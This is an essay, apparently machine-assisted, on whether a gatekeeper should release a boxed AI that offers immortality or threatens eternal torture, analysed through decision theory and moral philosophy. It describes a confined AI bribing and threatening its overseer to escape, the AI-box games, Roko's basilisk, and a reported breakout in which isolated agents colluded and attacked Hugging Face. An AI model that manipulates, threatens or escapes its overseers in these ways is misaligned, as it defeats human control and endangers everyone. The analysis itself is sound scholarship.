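# Would a rational person release a confined AI for immortality or under threat of eternal torture?

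## The confined AI's offer and its threat

An AI box is an isolated computer system that keeps an artificial intelligence from acting on the outside world except by talking to the people who run it. If nobody knows whether a very capable AI is dangerous, its builders can confine it until they find out. In a thought experiment based on this idea, a confined AI talks to one person, the gatekeeper, who alone can release it or shut it down. Releasing it would probably destroy the world. The AI promises her endless life or endless pleasure if she lets it out, or threatens her with endless torture if she does not.

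Decision theory and game theory both bear on whether a rational gatekeeper could ever agree to release the AI. Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when she is unsure what will follow, and game theory studies choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses. The obvious answer is no, and it may well be right, but identifying which step in the case for release fails is harder than it looks.

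### The scene and its history

The gatekeeper has three choices.

| Choice | The world | The gatekeeper afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Probably ends | The AI is free to reward her, ignore her or harm her |
| Keep confined | Survives for now | The AI can reach her only if it gets out some other way |
| Shut down | Survives this AI | Only a later AI acting for this one could punish her |

The second and third choices are both refusals, but they affect the threat differently. If she leaves the AI switched on, it may still escape another way, for instance through a more pliable gatekeeper, and then punish her. If she shuts it down, it would need a successor, meaning a later AI that shares its goals, to carry out the threat.

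An offer is a proposal to make someone better off than she would otherwise be, on the condition that she complies, while a threat is a declared intention to make her worse off if she refuses. An AI that withholds endless life from a gatekeeper who refuses to release it has not threatened her, because she was going to die anyway.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, published the best-known version of the scene on a web page in 2002. People kept telling him that they could simply refuse to release a confined AI, whatever it said. He proposed a bet in which he would play the AI over a private text chat and the other person would play the gatekeeper and keep talking for at least two hours. He would pay if he was still in the box at the end. Nathan Russell took the bet for $10 in March 2002, and David McFadzean took it for $20 in July. Both let him out. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: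 AI-Box Experiments*, a mailing-list message from that July, refused to publish the conversations because he thought readers would only decide that the same words would never have worked on them. He says he later played three more games for larger sums, winning the first and losing the other two.

Yudkowsky's rules let the person playing the AI promise anything within the fiction but forbid real-world promises. The gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or none. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", and they are even weaker evidence on whether release would be rational, because every player knew that no world would end and nobody would live for ever. A win for the AI shows that one person persuaded another to type a phrase. It doesn't show whether typing it would have been a sound decision with real stakes. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, Datawitch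 describes a later game that ended in release after about four hours. In the comments, other players said they had won easily as gatekeeper, and one wondered how many such wins go unreported.

In 2010, discussion on a web forum turned to threats. Members argued over a scene by the researcher Stuart Armstrong in which the AI threatens to torture simulated copies of the gatekeeper, and later that year over "Roko's basilisk", a future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help to build it. Some said they would switch off any AI that made such a threat, and that an AI able to predict this would not make one. Others asked what happens if the AI has bound itself to carry out its threat no matter how they respond. Popular retellings have since combined the threat with the offer. In Vice's *How a Superintelligent AI Could Convince You That You're a Simulation*, people who release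 the AI get unending euphoria and those who refuse get unending torment.

Present AI systems resemble the scene only in part. Developers run AI agents in isolation, and that isolation can fail. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that OpenAI's agents had broken out of a security evaluation in July and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had traded more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack. But no gatekeeper released them in response to an offer. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, which had ended a week earlier, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). The thought experiment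 instead has a single AI, a box with no technical way out and one person who knows what she is deciding. It also grants the AI the power to provide endless life, which no present system has. These idealisations are useful because they leave only the gatekeeper's reasons to examine.

### Two arguments for release

The argument from the offer runs as follows.

- (O1) For the gatekeeper, the endless reward outweighs everything that she loses with the world.
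- (O2) It is rational for her to act on that balance.
- (O3) Once free, the AI would pay.
- So she should release it.

The argument from the threat has a similar shape.

- (T1) The punishment would be worse for the gatekeeper than release.
- (T2) If she refuses, the AI, or another acting for it, would inflict the punishment.
- (T3) Yielding is her best response.
- So she should release it.

O1 concerns what the gatekeeper values, and her losses would include the people she loves and whatever she hoped would outlast her. O2 concerns what rationality permits. A reader can grant that the reward is worth more to her than the world is and still deny that it is rational for her to accept it at everyone else's expense. O3 is a prediction about how the AI will act once it has what it wanted. Refuting any one of the three is enough to defeat the argument for release.

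The threat could succeed even if the offer fails, because someone who thinks endless life would be worthless, and so rejects O1, may still dread endless torture and accept T1. T3 is a further claim that does not follow from T1 and T2. Suppose the AI threatens only people it expects to give in. A gatekeeper who is plainly going to refuse then never hears the threat, because a willingness to yield is what prompts it.

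### Utility, expected utility and choices in sequence

Utility is a number that measures how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another. Suppose someone prefers coffee to tea and tea to water, and we assign coffee a utility of 1 and water a utility of 0. If she likes getting tea for certain exactly as much as a coin toss between coffee and water, tea has a utility of 0.5 for her. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale. Utility can also include concern for others, so if the gatekeeper cares about strangers, what happens to them is part of her utility.

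Expected utility is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then summed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* introduces it with a student who wonders whether to study for an exam. Either he will pass or he will fail, he reasons, and either way the effort changes nothing, so he should not bother. His mistake is to ignore that studying makes passing likelier. Give passing a utility of 10 and the effort a cost of 2, and let the chance of passing be 80% if he studies and 30% if he does not:

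- Study: 0.8 × (10 − 2) + 0.2 × (−2) = 6
- Do not study: 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the general rule that the states in a table of choices must be independent of the acts. A gatekeeper could break this rule by reasoning that the world will either end or not, so she may as well collect the reward. Her reasoning fails because whether the world ends depends largely on what she does.

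The same arithmetic shows how O1 and O3 work together. Suppose the gatekeeper assigns a utility of −100 to the loss of the world, 500 to endless life and 0 to keeping the AI confined, and that release ends the world for certain. If *q* is the probability that the AI grants her endless life, the expected utility of release is 500*q* − 100. The break-even point is *q* = 20%. At 10% the expected utility is −50, so she should refuse, and at 30% it is +50. If she values the reward at 10,000, the break-even point drops to 1%, so the more the AI offers, the less she has to trust it for the sum to favour release.

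The value of *q* should depend on what the AI would choose. Backward induction solves a sequence of choices by working out the last one first. Suppose a buyer considers paying 10 in advance for goods that are worth 15 to her and cost the seller 4 to send. The seller chooses last. Once paid, the seller ends up with 6 if she sends the goods and 10 if she keeps them, so she keeps them if she cares only about money. The buyer foresees this and does not pay, so they miss a trade that would have left both better off. In the AI's offer, the gatekeeper is in the buyer's position because she delivers first and the AI chooses last.

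A commitment is an arrangement that makes an agent carry out an act later even if it would then prefer not to. If the seller leaves a deposit of 5 with a third party who returns it only on delivery, keeping the goods now leaves her with 5 and sending them leaves her with 6. The buyer can work out that she will send them, and so pays. The deposit helps the seller because it takes away an option she would otherwise have used.

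It also distinguishes sincere promises from credible ones, which people tend to confuse when they ask whether to believe a promise. A promise is sincere if the speaker means it at the time, and credible if the hearer has reason to expect the speaker to carry it out. A friend who swears tonight that he will be up at five for a run may mean it, but anyone who knows him may still expect him to sleep in. A debtor who would love to default makes a credible but insincere promise if his employer pays the instalments straight out of his wages. O3 needs a credible promise, so it would not be enough for a gatekeeper to look into the AI's mind and find it sincere. T2 likewise needs a credible threat, since an AI angered by a refusal may have no motive to spend effort on punishment afterwards.

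### Newcomb's problem and three decision theories

So far the probabilities have depended on the gatekeeper's act through cause and effect. That changes when the other party acts on a prediction of what she will do. The standard case is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box, and she may take either the opaque box alone or both. The opaque box already holds $1,000,000 if a predictor foresaw that she would take it alone, and nothing if the predictor foresaw that she would take both. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), the predictor has been right 99% of the time.

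| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory tells the agent to choose the act that would be the best news to learn she had chosen. It uses the probability of each prediction given her act, and dollars can stand in for utility:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
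- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So she should take one box. The predictor could be much less accurate than 99%, since taking one box has the higher expected payoff whenever the accuracy *r* is above 50.05%.

Causal decision theory tells her to choose the act whose effects are best. The money is already in the box or it is not, and nothing she does now can alter that. Call the probability that the box is full *p*. It is the same *p* whichever act she picks:

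- One box: $1,000,000 × *p*
- Both boxes: $1,000,000 × *p* + $1,000

Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one for every value of *p*. But an agent who reasons this way is easy to predict, and she usually gets $1,000.

Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed as a rival to both, tells the agent to choose as if she were deciding what her decision procedure outputs everywhere that anyone runs or predicts it. They compare the agent and the predictor's model of her to two calculators. If both work and someone enters 6288 + 1048 on each, both display 7336, though neither affects the other. Likewise, the agent should assume that if she takes both boxes, the predictor's model of her does too. She therefore takes only the opaque box, which is 99% likely to be full if her procedure outputs "one box" and 99% likely to be empty if it outputs "both".

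Functional and evidential theory give the same advice in this problem but differ in the smoking lesion problem, where a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of its carriers a fatal cancer. Smoking itself is harmless, and people without the lesion have a 1% risk of the cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000. Suppose that 90% of smokers and 10% of abstainers carry the lesion. The expected value under evidential theory is $109,000 for smoking and $892,000 for abstaining, so the theory recommends abstaining, even though abstaining cannot protect her from the cancer. Causal theory recommends smoking. Functional theory does too, because the lesion, unlike a predictor, does not model anyone's reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that refined versions of evidential theory also recommend smoking, but those versions recommend taking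 both boxes in Newcomb's problem too.

The three theories also differ on what an agent should do when she faces a copy of herself. Suppose an agent and her psychological twin are in separate rooms, and each must choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $1,000,000 each, and if both defect, they get $1,000 each. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. The philosopher David Lewis showed in 1979 that this is Newcomb's problem with the twin in the predictor's place. Under causal theory both twins defect, while under evidential and functional theory they cooperate.

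Defenders of causal theory usually answer the charge that their followers end up poorer by saying that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. A predictor could just as well pay people for choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet, and that wouldn't make it rational to choose alphabetically. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that such a predictor pays for a particular way of deciding, whereas Newcomb's predictor pays for the act she foresees, however the agent arrives at it. That seems right, but a causal theorist can accept it and still maintain that leaving $1,000 behind gains nothing once the boxes are on the table.

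The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a middle position. A causal theorist can agree that someone who expects to meet the predictor should train herself to take one box, because the training affects the prediction, and still hold that taking one box is irrational when the time comes. The theorist would also gladly bind herself in advance if she could. This removes much of the disagreement about people who have had time to prepare. It helps less with an unprepared gatekeeper who finds the threat already on the screen.

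An AI that can foresee how she will respond is in roughly the same position as the predictor in Newcomb's problem. Under causal decision theory, she takes the threat as given and compares the consequences of yielding and refusing. Under functional decision theory, she also considers how likely she was to receive the threat at all if her way of deciding leads her to refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that agents who follow functional decision theory resist extortion. If they are right, T3 can fail even when T1 and T2 are true.

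## Whether reason forbids destroying the world for personal gain

According to premise O2, it is rational for the gatekeeper to accept the offer if the endless reward outweighs everything she would lose. Some readers find this obvious and others mad, often because they mean different things by "rational". Philosophers use the word for at least three standards, and a gatekeeper who accepts the offer can meet one while failing another.

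| Standard | What it asks of her | If she accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Her preferences fit together, and her choices fit her preferences and beliefs | Rational, if she does want the reward more than the world and chooses accordingly elsewhere |
| Self-interest | She does whatever makes her own life go best | Rational, if the AI will pay and the reward is as good for her as it sounds |
| Response to reasons | She gives each consideration the weight it deserves, including other people's lives | Mistaken on most accounts, because billions of deaths count heavily against a benefit to one person |

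Expected utility theory treats rationality as consistency. It requires only that the gatekeeper's preferences fit together, whatever they are, but she can still fail that test. Suppose she would give up five years of her life to save a city of strangers, but would also let the same city die in exchange for one extra year. The first choice implies that the city is worth more to her than five years of her life, and the second implies that it is worth less than one. Accepting the AI's offer is therefore rational on this theory only if it is consistent with everything else she would do for other people.

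### Hume's scratched finger

The best-known denial that reason forbids such a trade comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). Hume wrote that someone who prefers "the destruction of the whole world" to a scratch on his finger does nothing contrary to reason. On his view, we use reason to discover what is true and what causes what. A merchant uses arithmetic to find out what he owes, but only because he wants to settle the debt. Hume counted that want among the passions, which include every desire, fear and affection. A belief can be false because it represents the world as being a certain way, but a desire, like thirst, represents nothing, so it cannot contradict the truth.

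Hume thought a passion could be unreasonable in only two ways, and in both the fault lies in a belief. Someone may hope for or fear a thing that does not exist, or choose a means that will not get her what she wants. A gatekeeper who releases the AI because she wrongly expects it to keep its word has chosen a bad means. She would stop wanting to release it if she learned the truth, just as people stop wanting a fruit once they learn it tastes bad. If all her beliefs are correct, Hume would find no fault in her reasoning.

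That supports O2 less than it seems to. Hume went on to claim that it would be no more contrary to reason to choose his own total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest uneasiness. He added that it is not contrary to reason to prefer a lesser good of one's own to a greater one. So a gatekeeper who turns down endless life and dies at eighty does not act contrary to reason either, even if she agrees that endless life would have been better for her. On this view, reason does not forbid release, but it does not recommend it, and the argument from the offer works only if reason recommends release.

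As Philosophy Press explains, Hume held that actions are open to moral judgement, so letting others be destroyed can be vicious without being irrational. He also had an explanation for the common feeling that reason forbids the trade. Benevolence and kindness to children are often calm passions, which disturb the mind so little that people mistake them for reason.

### One's own good and everyone's

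The English philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, thought that reason does set ends for people and that these ends can conflict. He compared three methods of deciding what to do: following moral intuitions, pursuing one's own greatest happiness, and pursuing everyone's happiness impartially. Skorupski points out in *Three Methods and a Dualism* that Sidgwick based only the egoistic and impartial methods on practical reason, meaning reason applied to action. Sidgwick found no argument for giving either of these two methods priority over the other.

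In ordinary life duty and self-interest mostly agree, because people who harm others tend to suffer for it through the law, their reputation or their conscience. Sidgwick concluded that this agreement is often chiefly due to internal sanctions, such as remorse. Accepting the confined AI's offer would remove the external sanctions of law and reputation, since nobody would be left to punish the gatekeeper or think badly of her. It may remove remorse too, if an AI that can provide endless pleasure can also stop her from feeling guilty.

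In the rare cases where duty and self-interest plainly conflict, Sidgwick wrote, practical reason would be "divided against itself" and would cease to motivate anyone in either direction, leaving non-rational impulses to decide. *The sanctions of utilitarianism* quotes his dismay at the end of his first edition, where he says that the dualism reduces "the Cosmos of Duty" to chaos. A God who rewards the dutiful would remove the conflict by making duty serve self-interest. The AI's offer widens the conflict by attaching the largest conceivable reward to the worst conceivable act.

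If Sidgwick is right, O2 is true in the sense that egoism is a rational method the gatekeeper may follow, but refusal is at least as rational. *Sidgwick and the dualism of practical reason* (Frankena, 1974) traces the problem to Sidgwick's treatment of both principles as self-evident and absolute. If both are absolute, the number of deaths makes no difference, and a gatekeeper could rationally destroy the world for one extra pleasant afternoon. Anyone who finds this absurd already thinks that the two kinds of reason can be weighed against each other, at least roughly, in which case the size of the reward and the number of victims both matter.

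Derek Parfit argued at length against the egoistic side in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He criticised what he called the self-interest theory, which holds that each person has most reason to do whatever would make her own life as a whole go best for her. The theory forbids her to favour today over next year, because both belong to her life, but it requires her to favour herself over other people. Parfit argued that this combination is hard to defend. If a pain next year matters as much as a pain today because it hurts as much, then a stranger's pain should matter for the same reason. If the gatekeeper replies that a reason can depend on whose pain it is, she has to explain why it cannot also depend on when the pain comes or on what she cares about now.

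Parfit preferred a theory on which people have most reason to pursue their present aims, so long as those aims are not themselves irrational. He illustrated this condition with a man who cares about his future pain in the usual way unless it will fall on a Tuesday, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. The man has no false beliefs and is consistent, so he passes Hume's test, yet most people think something is wrong with his preference beyond its being unusual. If they are right, preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger could be irrational in the same way. A determined follower of Hume will answer that both preferences are only very strange, and it is difficult to see what argument could change his mind.

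Parfit's work on personal identity raises a bigger problem for an offer of endless life. He argued that what matters in survival is psychological connection, such as the memories, intentions and character that link a person at one time to a person at another. These links fade with time. A woman of eighty may remember little of being ten, and someone living a million years after the release might have no memory, friend or ambition in common with the gatekeeper. To accept out of self-interest, the gatekeeper must care a great deal about that remote person and hardly at all about the people around her now, some of whom share more of her memories and hopes. She could answer that an unbroken chain of overlapping links makes the remote person her, and many philosophers think that identity matters in its own right. Even if Parfit is correct, caring less about her distant self only makes the reward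 smaller and doesn't make her care about anyone else.

Kantians dispute O2 directly. The Dish's *The Philosopher Of The Passions* (2011) quotes Elizabeth Radcliffe, who describes them as holding, against Hume, that reason has authority over desires. Some of them believe that people can use reason to work out which ends to adopt. Immanuel Kant's own test was whether one could will that everyone act on the same principle. The gatekeeper's principle is roughly "I will let everyone else die whenever that gets me a longer life". She cannot will that everyone live by it, because anyone else offered the same bargain would then sacrifice her. She might object that there is only one confined AI and that she is the one talking to it, so nobody else will ever be able to make that choice. But Kant's test concerns what she could will for whoever is in her position. The argument is weakest against a person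 who does not care whether she could justify herself in this way. She may be unmoved by the test, and Kantians have to show that she is then reasoning badly and not simply being wicked.

Contractualists ask what a person could justify to each of the others affected. In T. M. Scanlon's version, from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong if others could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. It seems obvious that eight billion people could reject a principle that let the gatekeeper kill them for a reward. But Scanlon compares individuals' complaints one at a time and does not add them up. Each victim loses perhaps forty years, while the gatekeeper misses an endless life if she refuses, so her complaint is the larger one if only size counts. To avoid that result, a contractualist has to say that a complaint against being killed is different in kind from a complaint about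 missing a benefit, and that nobody has a claim to years that can only be had by killing. This reply depends on a prior view about killing. That view is plausible, but the offer tests it more severely than everyday cases do.

Scanlon also calls people irrational only when they go against their own judgement of what they have reason to do. By that usage, a gatekeeper who sincerely sees no reason to spare anyone is wrong about the reasons she has, but not irrational.

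### What she loses with the world

Even a purely self-interested gatekeeper has to count what she would lose from her own life if the world were destroyed. Samuel Scheffler, an American philosopher, argued in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that this loss would be far greater than most people suppose. By "afterlife" he meant the continued existence of other people after one's own death. In his doomsday scenario, you live out your natural span, but the Earth is completely destroyed thirty days after you die.

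- (D1) People who learned this would be deeply dismayed, although it would not shorten their own lives by a day.
- (D2) They would also stop valuing many of the things they now do.
- (D3) People already know that they themselves will die, and that knowledge has no such effect.
- So the survival of other people after us matters more, for our ability to value things, than our own survival does.

D2 is what Scheffler called the afterlife conjecture. Bioethics Today's *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values* lists the pursuits he expected to suffer, starting with scientific and medical research, political activism, the reform of institutions and having children. A cancer researcher, for example, would understandably give up if nobody would be alive to use the cure. The list also includes art, music, history and philosophy and, more tentatively, food, drink and sex.

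The doomsday scenario is confounded because the people you love might die early and violently. Scheffler therefore added a second case, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humanity has become infertile. Everyone now alive lives a normal life, but no one is born after them. James describes a world of apathy and vague illness, which Scheffler found believable. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Death and the Afterlife*, if Scheffler is right, whether things matter to us depends more on confidence that others will live on than on any belief in a personal life after death. According to an MIT OpenCourseWare handout, it would also mean that we are less egoistic than we think.

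Each step has drawn objections. Danaher, writing for IEET, sympathises with D1 but warns that arguments from intuition are risky because some people might be wholly indifferent. D2 is strongest for work whose benefits come later and weakest for pleasures that are complete in themselves. Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife* suggests only that the demoralisation would "perhaps" reach those pleasures too. Gray (2017), in *Scheffler's "Afterlife Conjecture" is Not That Compelling*, argues that both scenarios might leave value and meaning intact, and other critics think that people could find enough worthwhile projects to make up for the lost ones. Susan Wolf, in a comment printed with the lectures, questioned whether despair would be justified, since everyone already knows that humanity will eventually die out and hardly anyone gives up on their work as a result.

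All of this rests on imagined reactions and a novel, so D2 is not an established fact about people. It also applies imperfectly to the gatekeeper. Her loss is worse than that of anyone in the doomsday scenario, because she ends the world herself and lives on to miss it. But unlike her, Scheffler's subjects will die. If people care about posterity partly because others can carry on what they leave unfinished, an immortal person may need posterity less.

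How much she loses also depends on what self-interest is. If her life goes well only to the extent that it is pleasant, an AI that can supply endless pleasure can make up for all her losses and her grief. If it goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants, and she wants her children to grow up, no amount of pleasure gives her that. If friendship and achievement are good for her whether or not she enjoys or wants them, she loses most of those too, with only the AI for company. On the last two views, O1 is much harder to establish than it looks, even for an egoist.

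### How little concern for strangers it takes to refuse

Most people are not egoists, and a small amount of concern goes a long way when the victims number in the billions. Suppose that release is certain to kill 8 billion people who have 40 years left on average. They lose 8 × 10⁹ × 40 = 3.2 × 10¹¹ person-years. Let the gatekeeper value one of her own years at 1 and a stranger's year at *w*. If release gains her *G* extra years, she should refuse whenever

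*w* × 3.2 × 10¹¹ > *G*

For a gain of a million years, the break-even value of *w* is 10⁶ / (3.2 × 10¹¹), or about three millionths, so she should refuse if a year of a stranger's life is worth more to her than about 99 seconds of her own.

| Years she gains | Break-even *w* | Her own time per stranger's year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁹ | A tenth of a second |
| 1 million | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 99 seconds |
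| 1 billion | 0.0031 | 27 hours |
| 320 billion | 1 | One year |
| Endless | None | No finite amount is enough |

Love for her family and friends would not be enough to make her refuse. If she valued some people's years as much as her own and everyone else's at nothing, the first group would have to include 25,000 people before she turned down a million years of life. Even slight concern for strangers, however, would be enough.

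Scheffler's conjecture lowers the break-even *w* further. If losing everyone else made each later year worth a tenth of a year now, a million years would count as 100,000, and the break-even *w* would drop to about three ten-millionths. Counting people not yet born also lowers it. If humanity would otherwise have lasted another million years at its present size, the loss would be 8 × 10¹⁵ person-years, and she should refuse a million years for any *w* above about one ten-billionth.

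An endless gain changes the result. If each further year is worth at least some fixed amount to her, her gain exceeds any finite loss, however large *w* is. A tenth of an endless gain is still endless, so the conjecture would change this only if life after the world's end were worth nothing to her, or if its value dwindled fast enough. As the last rows of the table show, even a gatekeeper who values every stranger exactly as much as herself should accept once the gain passes 320 billion years. She is then what Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), called a utility monster, a being who gains so much from other people's sacrifices that, under a theory that adds up welfare, they should all submit.

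So Sidgwick's two methods both wrongly favor accepting the reward when it is endless. Adding up everyone's welfare impartially is not enough to justify refusing it. That requires a limit on what endless life is worth, an equally endless loss to weigh against it, or a reason against killing that doesn't depend on adding up gains and losses.

### What people pay to spare a stranger pain

Whether actual people care about strangers as much as the finite cases require is partly an empirical question. Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2014), in *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making*, studied it with money and electric shocks. Medical Xpress' *Most people would rather harm themselves than others for profit* (2014) describes an experiment with 80 pairs of strangers. In each pair, one person, the decider, made 150 to 160 choices alone between more money with more shocks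 and less money with fewer, such as 10 shocks for £15 or 7 shocks for £10. The decider always kept the money, but the shocks were for the decider in half the choices and for the other person in the other half. The shocks were mildly painful, and the researchers matched them to each person's pain threshold. Neither person learned who the other was, and the researchers carried out one of the choices at the end.

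| Average price per shock | Own shocks | Stranger's shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Money given up to prevent one | 20p | 40p |
| Money required to add one | 30p | 50p |

At these rates, a decider gave up £4 to spare herself 20 shocks and £8 to spare a stranger the same number. If we read these prices as weights, a stranger's pain counted about 1.7 to 2 times as much as the decider's own. That is more than half a million times the weight needed to refuse a million years.

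*Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (Crockett, Siegel and colleagues, 2015) reproduced the effect in two placebo groups, who paid about 10p more per shock to spare others than to spare themselves. The difference was no longer significant in volunteers who had taken levodopa, a drug that raises dopamine levels. Crockett and colleagues suggest that people may act cautiously because they cannot tell how much a shock hurts someone else. If so, they pay more out of caution, not because they care more about strangers than about themselves.

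Volz, Welborn and colleagues (2017), in *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making*, also tested whether people would take shocks themselves so that a stranger would get money. The 63 participants were most reluctant to make this trade. They were again more reluctant to profit from a stranger's shocks than from their own. In *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference*, by Zhang, Ni and Li (2025), 80 people spared others more than themselves when extra shocks brought in more money, but not when extra shocks reduced a loss of money.

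That last result matters for the gatekeeper because she can think of endless life as a bonus on top of a normal life or as an escape from death. The experiment gives some reason to expect less generosity if she thinks of it as an escape. The threat is even further from the original design, since it sets her own pain against harm to others and involves no money. The closest match is probably *Social redistribution of pain and money*, in which 47 people divided 24 shocks between themselves and someone else. They gave away 12.16 on average, or about half.

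We can learn little from this about a choice with the world at stake. Crockett's deciders could make at most £20 on a trial, and one person would receive no more than 20 bearable shocks. They might weigh gain against harm differently if the gain were a million years of life or the harm fell on 8 billion people. The same deciders gave only about 20% of their winnings to charity when they had the chance, so their concern for strangers varied widely even within one session. Even if every decider had been willing to destroy the world for a pound, their willingness would not have shown that they had good reason to want that.

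## What endless life or pleasure is worth to one person

An endless life is bound to outweigh every finite loss only if the total value of its years to the gatekeeper grows without limit. Premise O1 is easiest to defend on that assumption, but the assumption may be false even if the AI is certain to grant the endless life it promises.

People also use "immortality" to mean quite different rewards. The most modest is freedom from ageing, which the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Benjamin Mitchell-Yellin call medical immortality. Illness and old age could no longer kill her, but accidents and murderers still could. If her risk of a fatal accident stayed at 1 in 2,000 a year, she would live another 2,000 years on average and have less than a 1% chance of lasting 10,000. By the previous section's arithmetic, she should turn this down if she values a year of a stranger's life more than a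 fifth of a second of her own.

A larger reward is a very long life that she can end when she has had enough. A life that cannot end is a still larger reward, and a more dangerous one. New Statesman's *Is the quest for immortality worse than death* (2019) asks readers whether they would take an elixir of life if nobody could reverse it and suicide were impossible. The AI might also offer endless pleasure without the friends, work or knowledge that usually come with a good life.

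### The Makropulos case

The English philosopher Bernard Williams argued in a 1973 essay that an endless life would be unlivable for creatures like us. He took his example from a play by Karel Čapek, in which Elina Makropulos drinks an elixir that keeps her at the age of 37 for 300 years. By then everything bores her, so she refuses the next dose and dies.

Williams distinguished two kinds of desire. A conditional desire, such as the desire for water, depends on being alive and gives nobody a reason to stay alive. A categorical desire, such as wanting to finish a novel or see one's children grow up, does give such a reason. Using this distinction, Pereira and Timmerman (2020), in *The (un)desirability of immortality*, reconstruct his argument in steps that come to this:

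- (M1) Given enough time, a person satisfies or loses interest in every categorical desire she has.
- (M2) She then either has none left and becomes intolerably bored, or develops new ones.
- (M3) If she is that bored, she has no reason to go on living.
- (M4) If her desires are all new, the survivor is too unlike her for her to have reason now to want that life.
- So she has no reason now to want to live beyond that point.

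If Williams's argument works, endless life is worth only as much as the years before boredom sets in, perhaps a few centuries. If the gatekeeper can choose to die, she can stop after the good centuries, as Makropulos did. If she can't, she will then be bored forever, and could end up far worse off than if she had died at eighty. Samuel Scheffler objects, as Danaher reports for IEET, that Williams's examples are not really about immortality. That seems fair, since Makropulos is bored after a finite time, but it makes the offer worse, because even a very long finite life would have the same fault.

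Most critics attack M1. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin point to projects that never finish, such as reading every novel, because people keep writing new ones. Others suggest pursuing justice, or mastering every musical instrument and then inventing more. Shelly Kagan answers that such a project can still go stale. He argues that after someone has seen billions of great paintings, the next one is new but no longer engages them in a new way. Pereira and Timmerman call this kind of answer ad hoc, because no plausible principle determines how fast the value falls. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin also think it absurd that, after enough close friendships, another would add nothing to a life.

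Fischer's own reply from 1994 is that some pleasures exhaust themselves while others are repeatable. Solving a particular mathematical problem is less satisfying the second time, but one can keep enjoying a favourite song or a firework display, so long as there are breaks in between. The philosophy site Against Professional Philosophy (2020) summarises his complaint as being that Williams overlooked repeatable pleasures altogether. Christopher Belshaw adds that boredom requires memory. Someone is tired of *Hamlet* at the twentieth performance partly because she remembers the other nineteen, and over thousands of years she would forget most of them. Such a life would not be boring, but Roy Perrett finds the prospect "nauseating" because she would keep losing track of her own progress.

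These replies suit an immortal in a populated world better than they suit the gatekeeper. Once she has released the AI, nobody will write new novels for her, become her friend or need justice. She would depend on the AI to provide all of these things. Thaddeus Metz's objection to M3 has the same problem. He argues that Mother Teresa's life would have been meaningful even if every moment had bored her, because she helped so many people, but the gatekeeper would have nobody to help. Songs, food and sunsets could more easily remain available after the end of the world, if the AI chose to supply them.

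M4 rests on an intuition that Jeff McMahan tested with a case called The Cure. A twenty-year-old has an illness that will kill her within five years. A treatment would give her about sixty happy years but change her personality so much that she would hate the music she loves now and drop her closest friends. Pereira and Timmerman expect most people to hesitate or refuse. Sophie-Grace Chappell replies that an immortal's projects would change gradually, overlapping like the threads of a rope, but Marya Schechtman argues that a person can lose her identity slowly as well as quickly. David Benatar's objection is more damaging. A small child has none of the desires she will have at forty and might find her adult self baffling, yet she plainly has reason to want to grow up. If so, a complete change of desires cannot by itself remove the reason to survive. The gatekeeper may still care less about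 a future self who is like a stranger to her, as Parfit thought, but M4 requires her to have no reason to care at all.

Nobody knows in advance whether she would enjoy living for ever. Gorman concludes that some people with special psychological features may be able to, but that no one has good reason to bet on being one of them. To find out, a person would have to live far longer than anyone has. Pereira and Timmerman reply that refusing is just as risky, because she might miss an infinite good. Their reply depends on the good years adding up without limit, which is disputed. They also treat all forms of immortality alike, although a gatekeeper risks little by trying a form she can leave and much more by accepting one she would have to endure for ever.

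Being unable to die might also weaken her motivation. Aaron Smuts argues that immortals would lose nothing by putting things off, and so would never start. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin reply that medically immortal people could still be killed by a falling tree, so they would have reason to hurry. That reply doesn't apply to someone who cannot die at all, but Pereira and Timmerman suggest that she might still prefer to have her pleasures sooner rather than later, as people do now.

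### Haydn and the oyster

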